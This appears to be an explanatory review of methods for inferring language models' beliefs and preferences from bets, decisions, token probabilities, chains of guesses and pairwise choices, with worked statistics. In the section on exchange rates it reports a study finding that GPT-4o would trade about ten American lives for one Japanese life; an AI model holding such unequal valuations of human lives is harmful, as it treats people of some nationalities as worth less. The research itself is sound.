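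Inferring a probability from choices that are not bets requires further assumptions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) infers what a model believes from the experiments it proposes, by counting how often it picks each option for each component and blending the counts with a uniform distribution. The blending can make a strong preference look weak. If a model proposes ten experiments and picks the same one of 20 amino acids in all of them, the formula gives that amino acid a probability of only 37%. Treating each component separately also loses information about which combinations work well together. Finally, a model may propose an option because testing it would be informative, so the option it picks most often may not be the one it expects to succeed.

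### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder handle noisy and inconsistent choices differently, by inferring one latent belief from many answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. For each case, a language model gave one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve used the three matched instructions described earlier (a probability threshold, a ratio of error costs and a bet), each set for gains of two, four, nine and nineteen points. At each gain, these three *framings* differ in wording but not in payoffs.

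The belief about a case is a latent variable *z* between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no decision *j*, the log-odds that the model acts are

log-odds(act) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds(*z*), with β*ⱼ* above zero.

The condition on β means that a higher belief always makes acting more likely. The decision threshold is the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time, where log-odds(*z*) equals −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*. A larger β makes behaviour change more sharply around the threshold. With a threshold of 20% and a β of 2, the model acts on 16% of occasions when *z* is 10% and on 75% when *z* is 30%. With a β of 10, it almost never acts when *z* is 10% and almost always acts when *z* is 30%.

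For the numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder instead assume that the model's stated number is *z* on average, and they estimate how widely it varies around *z*. They also assume that the sixteen answers are independent once *z* is fixed, so any correlation between them must come from *z*.

Smolin and Wilder used about 80% of the cases to fit these rules and choose when to stop fitting. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgements, and the judgements from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-back answers and ranked most of them correctly. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers, and letting the relation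 between belief and action be curved. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, so they found no sign that a second latent number influenced the answers.

One number could predict rankings well without being a belief in any demanding sense. A rough score for how ill a patient looks would put most of the answers about kidney disease in the right order. A harder test replaces the separate rule for each decision with one shared rule:

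log-odds(act) = α + β × [log-odds(*z*) − log-odds(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. The rule now has to work for costs or bets it has never seen, using only the stated payoffs. For the strongest models it did, both when they held back one framing and when they held back a whole domain. For weaker models, predictions were considerably less accurate than when each decision had its own rule.

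### How much one stated probability captures

To see whether they could avoid asking 16 questions about every case, Smolin and Wilder tested how well a single stated probability predicts the other 15 answers. They predicted each of those answers twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from all the remaining answers, and compared how far each set of predictions beat guessing. If predictions from the full set ranked 90% of pairs correctly and those from the stated probability ranked 87%, the stated probability would capture 37/40, or about 93%, of the full set's improvement over the 50% expected by chance. For the best models, the actual share was over 90%.

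A strong model's direct answers are therefore nearly as good as a long series of bets and decisions for ranking cases. The result is weaker evidence about the level of those answers, because doubling every stated probability would change neither the order of the cases nor the share captured.

The method cannot show that a model's real beliefs are systematically lower or higher than the probabilities it states, because it fixes the scale of *z* to those stated probabilities. Suppose such doubling occurs throughout, so that a model states 30% whenever it acts on 15%. The fit would place *z* at about 30% and the model's threshold for acting at 40%, when the instructions imply 20%. The model would then wrongly appear to act too late. For the refused bet in the opening example, the fit would likewise keep the stated 30% and attribute the refusal to a high threshold.

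The thresholds still provide some evidence, because misstated probabilities cannot fully explain why weaker models often had a higher threshold for bets. Doubling every stated probability, for example, would shift the thresholds in all three framings in the same way. A dislike of gambling would shift only the threshold for bets, and Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could account for the difference. They take no position on whether risk aversion is irrational.

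For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings. This suggests that the model acts on the same probabilities it states, but its statements and decisions may not be independent measurements, because every prompt asked it to reason before answering. The model could have written "perhaps 15%" in its reasoning and compared that figure with the threshold. The agreement would then show only that it can repeat an estimate and apply a rule to it. Repeating the decisions without written reasoning would help to distinguish these possibilities. The instructed thresholds also stopped at 33.3%, so the experiment shows little about how models act on high probabilities.

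### Bets made after the same reasoning

The written reasoning also matters because it changes from one run to the next. In the experiment described earlier, these changes accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities that Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 gave for a single case, based on 750 answers from each model in each domain.

Smolin and Wilder also collected all sixteen answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers came after the same reasoning. Okcu and colleagues found a similar dependence on reasoning in their grid game, where the model's forced move followed reasoning that they had moved in from another decision.

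A researcher who asks for a probability in one conversation and offers a bet in another is comparing the results of two separate attempts to reason about the question. Part of any gap between the results may be ordinary variation between attempts. To remove it, the researcher can ask for both the probability and the betting decision after the same reasoning, or average over many conversations of each kind.

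### Bets that contradict the stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much less favourable conclusion than Smolin and Wilder. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave its probability for an event, then saw a market price and had $100 to bet on either side.

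Which side a model should bet on depends on the price. If it gives Yes a probability of 70%, it should bet on Yes when the market implies 60%, but on No when the market implies 80%, because Yes is then too expensive. How much it should bet depends on its goal. To maximise its average winnings, it should bet everything. To maximise the average logarithm of its wealth, it should use the Kelly rule, which stakes (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of its money on Yes when its probability *p* is above the market's probability *m*. For a fair coin with heads priced at 25%, the rule stakes a third of its money on heads.

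Pal and colleagues first tested the models on that coin. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the right amount every time, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. On the Metaculus questions, each model bet on the side implied by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the goal was to maximise logarithmic wealth, most models' bets were further from the best amount than a bet of zero.

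These are large failures, but several features of the test make them hard to interpret. If the market implies 45.4%, a model that gives 45% in one conversation and 46% in the next should switch which side it bets on. Such random variation could pull the match rate towards 50% but not below it, so the GPT results need another explanation.

The models may have bet on the outcome they considered more likely rather than the one the market had underpriced. A model that did this would wrongly bet on No at a belief of 30% and a price of 20%. The fair coin would not reveal this mistake, because heads and tails are equally likely and only the prices differ, but a coin that lands heads 30% of the time would. Alternatively, the prompt may have biased the bets, because its only worked example ended in a bet on Yes, whereas the coin prompt had an example for each side. Models chose the same side about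 90% of the time under the two goals, but this would also happen if the wording had pushed both sets of bets in the same direction. Counting Yes and No bets separately would help to settle this.

The market price also gives the forecaster information. A sensible forecaster who learns that many others say 45% might raise a 30% estimate to 40%. The best bet would still be on No, but it would be smaller, and a small change in the forecaster's reasoning could reverse it. Comparing the bet with a probability stated after seeing the price would be fairer.

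Pal and colleagues' other two experiments did not require a model to calculate a stake. In the first, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if unsure. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether models searched less, or stood by their answers more, as confidence rose. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. This scoring lets the threshold for "unsure" differ between models, so it is closer to Smolin and Wilder's test. The results were also better. Most search scores were positive but moderate, and the average scores for standing by an answer were 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

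They also report that well-calibrated models were hardly more consistent than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.17. This is weak evidence either way, because with seven models a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Pal and colleagues suspect that two explanations for the gap are both partly right. The ways they asked models for confidence may miss whatever the models act on, or the models may have no stable confidence at all.

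### Stakes without stated probabilities

A bet can also let the model choose how much to stake. In a small pilot reported in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predictors began with a million units of a fictional currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

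| Stake | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger stakes were clearly associated with better predictions. Todasco interprets stake size as a signal of confidence that a plain yes or no would not give. But the pilot did not collect probabilities, so it cannot show whether stakes and stated confidence agree.

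Stakes are also hard to convert into probabilities. A predictor interested only in average winnings should have put the maximum on about ten of the 150 predictions in the first round and almost nothing on the rest. Under the Kelly rule, staking 40,000 out of a million on a single even bet implies a probability of 52%, yet nearly all the bets above that size were right. The stakes rank the predictions, but any probabilities inferred from them depend on the betting strategy, which nobody has identified.

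Some of the pattern may have nothing to do with confidence in a particular answer. The predictors saw their results after each round. Their average funds grew from one million to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, while their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%, so later bets could be larger and more often correct. In one run, a predictor staked one unit on each of its 150 first-round predictions, and these made up about a sixth of the smallest bets. Comparing stakes within each round, as a share of the money available, would remove most of this effect.

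### Why the conclusions differ

Suppose a model always acts on half the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder's method would predict its choices almost perfectly, because their fit gives each decision its own threshold, and they would credit it with a coherent belief. Pal and colleagues would mark it wrong whenever the market price fell between the stated probability and the one it acted on. If it stated 30%, acted on 15% and saw a price of 20%, it would bet on No, although its stated probability favoured Yes. Both verdicts would be correct, because Smolin and Wilder test whether a single number underlies the answers, while Pal and colleagues test whether that number is the one the model states.

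The models also differ, with Pal and colleagues' seven dating from 2024 and 2025 and Smolin and Wilder's ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder also found poor agreement in their weaker models, so the two sets of results are more alike than the conclusions. Reasoning matters as well as age and size, since GPT-5.5 lost much of its consistency in Sun and colleagues' titrations when it could not reason. Some of Pal and colleagues' confidence measures also allowed no reasoning. For these, they took the probability that the model would reply "T" or "F" when asked whether an event would happen, and compared it with a bet that the model could reason about.

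The tasks also differ in how much work they require. Smolin and Wilder give the model all the details of a case and a simple choice. Pal and colleagues ask the model to forecast a real event, compare its forecast with a price, choose a side and work out an amount. An error at any of these steps counts as a gap between belief and action.

Some gaps between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions are probably real, because training can change the two separately. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on forecasts of severe hail and measured the extra expected loss from its decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding only good decisions reduced that loss by 0.184, but reduced the loss from acting on its stated probabilities by only 0.020. Rewarding only accurate probabilities reduced the two losses by 0.024 and 0.125, respectively. Agreement between the model's decisions and its stated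 probabilities fell by 12 percentage points under the first kind of training and 16 under the second. When the model read clinical notes, however, training on decisions alone raised agreement by 18 points. A forecaster using the hail model trained on decisions would do better to rely on when it issues warnings than on the chance of hail it states.

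## What do a model's token probabilities and repeated guesses reveal?

A bet reveals the probability a model acts on only if the observer knows how the model weighs gains against losses. Without using payoffs, a researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to different continuations of a text, or ask it for many guesses and study their distribution. Both methods still require assumptions about what makes one continuation or guess more likely than another.

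### Letting the model finish the sentence

Suppose a text describes a roll of a fair six-sided die and stops just before the result. The model's next-token probabilities give an implied estimate for each face. A face can be worded in several ways, so the researcher adds up the probabilities of all its wordings. Some probability also goes to text that names no face, so the researcher *renormalises* by dividing each face's total by the total for all six.

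| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "6" | 12% |
| "six" | 6% |
| Any other face, as a digit | 60% |
| Any other face, as a word | 12% |
| Anything else | 10% |

In this invented example, six has a total probability of 18% and all the faces together have 90%, so the implied chance of a six is 18/90, or 20%. A researcher who counted only digits would get 12/72, or one in six, and wrongly conclude that the model shows no bias towards six. If a wording takes several tokens, the researcher multiplies their probabilities. For example, if "de" has a probability of 10% and "pression" has 90% after it, "depression" has 9%.

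In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues compared completions with multiple-choice answers. They gave ten open models about 1,300 scenarios involving dice, coins, random picks between labelled options, and health statistics. They counted only the expected tokens and discarded other wordings, such as "five" for "5". The discarded probability averaged 2% or less for dice, but 24.9% for Mistral Small 24B on health statistics, where the model began formatting its answer in bold. With 24.9% discarded, a renormalised estimate of 50% could stand for anything from about 38% to 62%.

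The models usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their completions often favoured an outcome other than the most likely one. For a single set of fair coin flips, most models gave the highest probability to the most likely number of heads. They did much worse when the text also mentioned an earlier set of flips, although most still answered the matching multiple-choice questions well. Similarly, when the text gave clues about a die roll, every model completed it correctly if the clues left one possible result, but many favoured an unlikely result if several remained.

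In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was given a prompt in which 18% of healthcare workers are on surgical wards. Burnout affects 8% of these workers and 16% of the others, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%, respectively. A worker whose ward is unknown therefore has a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. When asked for the chance of anxiety, the model assigned 99.96% probability to the correct option, 11%. But when it had to complete a sentence naming the worker's most likely condition, it assigned 99.08% probability to anxiety. It then calculated both chances correctly and still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

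That 99.08% measures how strongly the model favoured "anxiety" as its answer before writing out any working, not the chance that the worker has anxiety. The correct completion is the most likely condition, so a model that had done the calculation should have given nearly all the probability to burnout. The completion is also harder than the multiple-choice question, because it requires three weighted averages and a comparison instead of a single weighted average.

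The random picks are harder still to interpret as beliefs. After reading that someone chooses at random between equally likely options A and B, the models gave A a probability of 72% to 99%. With six equally likely options, they gave it 24% to 79%. But a token probability is a prediction about what text comes next. Writers who make up a random choice may well pick A more often than chance would, so a perfect predictor of their writing would favour A even if it represented the options as equally likely. For real events, the method assumes that texts report outcomes about as often as they happen, but news reports, for example, mention far more plane crashes than safe landings.

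Token probabilities can contain information that written answers lack. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o had to predict values under a hidden rule that paired numbers, so that if 3 led to 8, then 8 led to 3. Its token probabilities favoured the right answer 21.4% of the time, compared with 9.0% when it reasoned step by step and 6.25% for guessing. This result comes from small samples and a single prompt template.

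### From token probabilities to choice rates

Token probabilities are more reliable as a measure of how often a model makes each choice. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4o whether it would buy Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. They asked 1,000 times at each of 16 prices for Pampers, from 25 to 40 cents each, while Huggies stayed at 30 cents. In each run they found the token that settled the choice, usually the start of a brand name after words such as "I would choose", and recorded the renormalised probabilities of the three options at that point.

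Sun and Zhang call these probabilities "model belief", but take no position on whether models have beliefs. They prove that the average probability over many runs equals the model's choice rate if the temperature is 1 and no filter removes unlikely tokens. For example, if the words before the brand name lead to a 90% probability of Pampers in half the runs and 50% in the other half, the model will choose Pampers in 70% of all runs, the average of the two probabilities.

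Recording a model's probabilities takes fewer runs than recording its choices because it removes the randomness of drawing the deciding token. Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with choices to estimate the effect of price to within 10%, with 95% confidence. The average variance between runs was 0.0046 for probabilities and 0.1109 for choices, so about 96% of the variance in choices came from drawing that token. If a model reasons at length, its choice may be largely settled before the deciding token, and recording probabilities would then save fewer runs. In a check with GPT-5.2, using probabilities reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about six.

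GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and chose them about half the time at 34 cents. Sun and Zhang then asked it to state the probability that it would choose each option. Its stated probability for Pampers was between about 42% and 49% at every price. At 25 cents, it stated a probability below 50% but chose Pampers nearly every time.

The choice rate is a fact about the model, so the stated percentages can be wrong in a way that a single 30% forecast of an illness cannot. One weakness of the comparison is that the prompt for percentages told the model not to just pick one brand, which may have encouraged an even split. Another is that choice rates depend on the answer format. Requiring a one-word answer made the demand curve steeper, though the nearly flat stated percentages did not match the choices in either format.

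### Chains of guesses

A model's guess about a particular case combines evidence about that case with a *prior*, which is what the model would expect without the evidence. *Iterated learning* is a way to isolate the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this method, which psychologists had already used with people, to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To study lifespans, they told the model a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. If it guessed 79, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 79, asked about a man of that age in a fresh prompt, and repeated the process.

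Each guess affects the next only through a randomly drawn age, while the model's own expectations influence every guess. The influence of the starting age should therefore fade, and in the ideal case the distribution of guesses comes to match the prior exactly. The argument assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule. After seeing data *d*, it gives each hypothesis *h* a *posterior* probability *p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*h*) × *p*(*d* | *h*)/*p*(*d*), and it draws its guess at random from these probabilities.

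Suppose the guesses already follow the prior, so *h* has probability *p*(*h*). The researcher generates data *d* from *h*, so the pair (*h*, *d*) has probability *p*(*h*) × *p*(*d* | *h*), which equals *p*(*d*) × *p*(*h* | *d*) by Bayes' rule. The model is then given only *d* and draws a new hypothesis *h*′ from *p*(*h*′ | *d*), so the pair (*h*′, *d*) has probability *p*(*d*) × *p*(*h*′ | *d*). This is the same distribution, so *h*′ also follows the prior, as does every later guess. If every hypothesis can lead to every other, as in the next example, the chain will reach the prior from any starting point.

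Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, have priors of 0.7 and 0.3. Each produces its own signal, *a* or *b*, 80% of the time and the other signal 20%.

| Signal | Probability that the next guess is A | Probability that the next guess is B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.56/0.62 = 0.903 | 0.097 |
| *b* | 0.14/0.38 = 0.368 | 0.632 |

When the current guess is A, the chance of switching to B is 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.632, or about 0.204. When it is B, the chance of switching to A is 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or about 0.475. The share of guesses that are A, *s*, settles when switches in the two directions balance, so *s* × 0.204 = (1 − *s*) × 0.475, which gives *s* = 0.70. The chain converges quickly in this example. If it starts at A, it has a 79.6% chance of being at A after one round, 73.1% after two and 71.0% after three.

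### What GPT-4's chains produced

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity, at temperature 1. Their everyday quantities were men's lifespans, film takings, the lengths of poems, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times. They compared the results with earlier chains of human guesses by eye, because the human data were available only as published graphs. The most common values matched, but the overall distributions sometimes differed. For example, people tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's guesses were more realistic.

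They also tested whether a recovered prior could predict other answers. They used chains to find GPT-4's prior for how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, then put that prior into a Bayesian model of its judgements on new data. For proteins that switch genes on, the typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the recovered prior had a slightly larger error (0.27 compared with 0.26), but its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgements (0.79 compared with 0.72). Overall, the recovered prior improved fairly little on the uniform one.

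Zhu and Griffiths then applied the method to events that GPT-4 was reluctant to date. One prompt asked it to suppose that AI would reach human-level intelligence by a certain year and to guess when AI would surpass humans in all areas. They drew the year for the next prompt at random between 2024 and that guess. The median guess for superhuman AI was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. When they asked about such events directly, most answers began with an apology and any dates were vague, such as "somewhere between 2040 and 2100". The chained prompts required a single year, which may explain some of the extra precision.

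The chains may also have measured the delay between human-level and superhuman AI rather than a date for either. Suppose the model adds nine and a half years to whatever year the prompt mentions. Because the researcher keeps drawing years from 2024 onwards, the chain would settle at a median of 2042 even if the model had no estimate of when either would arrive. One check would be to move the start of the range from 2024 to 2034. If the median also moved by ten years, the chain would be measuring the delay.

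A subtler problem with the lifespan chain is that the model's predictions may not fit the researcher's assumptions about how the data arise. Drawing an age uniformly between 1 and the predicted lifespan makes any particular age less likely for a man with a longer life. But a model asked about a random 40-year-old may base its prediction on all men who reach 40, without adjusting for this. The chain would then settle on the model's actual prior with each lifespan weighted by its length, so a life of 80 years would count twice as much as a life of 40.

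### When the model always gives its best guess

The proof requires the model to draw guesses at random from its posterior. In the two-hypothesis example, a model that always gave the more probable answer would say A after signal *a* and B after signal *b*. It would switch 20% of the time in either direction, so the chain would settle at 50% instead of the true prior of 70%. The same would happen for any prior between 20% and 80%, and above 80% the chain would always end at A.

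Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, argue that this kind of behaviour can produce a false prior in practice. Zhu and Griffiths had told GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. They used its answer as the coin's chance of heads, simulated ten new flips and repeated the process. Most chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, which would suggest that GPT-4 expects coins to be extremely biased.

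Cui and Yu offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model just repeats the observed proportion and answers 70 after seeing seven heads in ten. The next ten simulated flips will contain seven heads on average, but the number will vary by chance. Once a set contains ten heads or none, every later set will be the same. A chain that starts with seven heads will therefore end at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30%, regardless of the model's prior about coins.

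To detect this, Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads, because a chain that has converged on a prior should no longer depend on where it started. They tested six models, all released in 2024.

| Model | Where the coin chains settled |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, depending on the start |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Avoided all heads, roughly the reverse of GPT-4o |
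| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads, whatever the start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads, whatever the start |

GPT-4o mini clearly failed the test. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads wherever they started, but this was because the model avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only result a chain could not leave. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their account of its coin chains is plausible but unproven.

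On lifespans, all six models gave similar distributions whatever the starting age. Cui and Yu interpret this as evidence of random sampling, but a model that never sampled could also pass this test. For example, if a model answered 79 for every man under 75 and added five years to the age of anyone older, its chains would soon stop depending on their starting ages, and the supposed prior would be mostly a spike at 79. Repeating the question for a single age would be more informative. A model sampling from a sensible posterior for a 40-year-old man should sometimes answer 60 and sometimes 95, so one that nearly always answers 79 is giving its best guess instead.

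Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, propose a method that could work even if the model always answers the same question the same way, because the question itself is randomised. The model sees the current value and a randomly chosen alternative, and can stake a random amount between $0 and $100 to win $100 if the alternative is more plausible. If the model thinks there is a 70% chance that the alternative is more plausible, it should accept the bet, and so switch to the alternative, whenever the stake is below $70. This happens 70% of the time, so the rate of switching matches the model's probability.

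Llama 3.1 8B appeared to accept or refuse these bets at random. A larger model that reasoned step by step did better, which suggests that the calculation was too hard for the small model. The method also again requires knowing how the model weighs gains against losses.

### Does the model update correctly?

Evidence on whether models follow Bayes' rule is mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly updated as the rule requires when shown sequences of flips from biased coins. Most of their errors came from poor starting expectations.

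In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) found less consistent updating on real medical data. They asked models to predict outcomes using a simple weighted sum of features, such as a patient's measurements. They then fitted weights to the predictions to recover the prior they implied, and repeated this after showing a model some training examples. The new weights agreed with those that Bayes' rule would give for some datasets but not others.

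Capstick and colleagues also asked the models to state a prior directly, as a mean and standard deviation for each weight. These stated priors were more informative than the implied ones, and using them in an ordinary statistical model gave better predictions than asking the language model to predict each case. So a number recovered from a language model's behaviour is not always a better guide to what it has learned than its direct answer.

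A model's chain may settle even if the model does not update correctly. Choi and colleagues study chains with several variables, such as a cat's age, breed and coat, in which the model repeatedly replaces one value given the others. They point out that if the model never rules out any value, the chain settles on a single distribution, even when no set of joint probabilities fits the model's answers.

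For example, suppose a model assigns rain a 90% probability if people are carrying umbrellas and 10% if they are not, but also assigns umbrellas the same probability in rain and in dry weather. The first two answers imply that rain and umbrellas are related, which contradicts the others. A chain that randomly picks the weather or the umbrellas to update at each step will still settle, and it will be raining in 70% of the cases where people carry umbrellas. The model never gave that figure, which is a compromise between its inconsistent answers. A stable result is therefore not evidence that the model's probabilities are coherent.

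### How post-training narrows the guesses

Developers train a *base model* to predict text, then use *post-training* to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training can remove much of the variation that chains and repeated guesses depend on. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%, although the prompt had already supplied those figures.

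Jang and colleagues measured such failures by the share of probability that would have to move to turn the actual distribution into the requested one. Always choosing A when the target is 70% A scores 0.30, and a perfect match scores 0. For the open model OLMo 2, the average score rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after three successive stages of post-training. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.203 to 0.540 after post-training but fell to 0.168 in a version with extra training on code and other ordinary text. This suggests that the increase comes from training on instructions rather than from training in general. All three base models that Jang and colleagues compared with their post-trained versions still failed on the two most complicated targets.

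The same change is visible in token probabilities. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random and read the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, while the post-trained version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69.4%. Newer commercial models' choices are also uneven. When told to inspect four computer servers with equal probability, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose one of the servers only about once in a thousand calls.

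Raising the temperature does little to restore the missing variation. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the log-odds between GPT-4o's top two answers exceeded 14. A 70/30 split between those answers would require a temperature of about 17, but the commercial service allows a maximum of 2.

A model that fails to randomise on request does not necessarily give its best guess when asked to estimate a lifespan. But Jang and colleagues found a similar lack of variation when the prompt did not mention probabilities. They asked GPT-4o to answer opinion-survey questions as people of various ages, incomes and political parties. They tested some combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time. On 100 survey questions, the pooled answers of 100 imagined people gave a distribution 0.46 away from the real survey results, on the same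 scale as before. Asking the model directly for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance to 0.22.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that base models' probabilities match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes the match worse even when accuracy improves. But the assistant people use is a different system from the base model. The base model's probabilities may show what it learned from text, while the assistant's show how it will now answer. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. That 78% is a good estimate of how often GPT-4o will say 42, but it doesn't measure the probability the model would assign to 42 in a fair draw.

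## How are exchange rates recovered from pairwise choices?

GPT-4o's preference for 42 concerns a single question. With choice rates for many overlapping questions, researchers can look for one set of values that would account for them all, then work out how much of one good an AI system treats as worth one unit of another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That figure comes from two statistical models, the second fitted to the results of the first.

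### From choice rates to utilities

The first is a model of comparison that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each outcome's utility varies randomly from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around that outcome's average. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chooser therefore picks an outcome that is slightly better on average slightly more than half the time, and one that is far better almost always.

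Suppose outcomes 1 and 2 have average utilities μ₁ and μ₂, and their random variation is independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The probability of choosing outcome 1 is

Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)],

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. It is 50% at 0, 69% at 0.5, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2.

Researchers use this formula in reverse to calculate utilities from choice rates. Suppose, for simplicity, that the square root equals 1 for every pair. If a model picks a car over a holiday 84% of the time, and the holiday over a bicycle 69% of the time, the car is 1 unit above the holiday and the holiday is 0.5 above the bicycle. The car is then 1.5 units above the bicycle, so the model should pick the car over the bicycle 93% of the time. Researchers can test whether one set of utilities fits all three rates by asking the model to choose between the car and the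 bicycle.

As with the error costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred from diagnoses, the choice rates don't determine the scale of the utilities. They don't determine the origin either, because adding 10 to every average utility changes none of the differences. A rate near 100% is a poor measure of the size of a gap. A gap of 3 units gives a rate of 99.9% and a gap of 6 gives a slightly higher one, and twenty answers are too few to distinguish them. To measure large gaps, researchers need other outcomes with utilities in between.

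Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, described them as observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and repeated it with the options swapped. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on those that seemed close in utility and on outcomes with few comparisons so far.

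The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. This is good evidence that answers to this kind of question follow a rough ranking, although a ranking alone is not enough to determine an exchange rate.

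### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes consisting of *N* units of a good, for various values of *N*. They found the utility of each outcome as before, then fitted a curve to each good:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Because ln 1 is 0, *b* is the utility of a single unit. The slope *a* determines how fast utility rises with quantity. On this curve, going from one unit to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

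The exchange rate is the pair of quantities at which the two goods have equal utility. Setting *a*₁ ln *N*₁ + *b*₁ equal to *a*₂ ln *N*₂ + *b*₂ gives

*N*₂ = exp[(*a*₁ ln *N*₁ + *b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*₂].

Suppose both goods have a slope of 0.5 and *b* is higher by 1 for the first. One unit of the first good is then worth exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, units of the second. Because the slopes are equal, the rate is the same at every quantity, so 100 units of the first are worth about 740 of the second.

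When the slopes are unequal, the exchange rate depends on the quantity and on which good the calculation starts from. If the second good's slope is 0.4, one unit of the first equals 12.2 units of the second, but 100 units of the first equal about 3,850, or 38.5 each. Starting instead from one unit of the second good gives 0.135 units of the first, which implies a rate of 7.4. Mazeika and colleagues combine the two directions into one rate that works both ways, which hides the difference between them.

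### Small errors and large rates

The exponential in the formula turns small errors in utility into large errors in the rate. In the example with equal slopes, an error of 0.25 in *b* multiplies or divides the rate by exp(0.25/0.5), or about 1.65.

| Gap in *b* | How often one unit of the first good beats one of the second | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77% | 4.5 |
| 1.00 | 84% | 7.4 |
| 1.25 | 89% | 12.2 |

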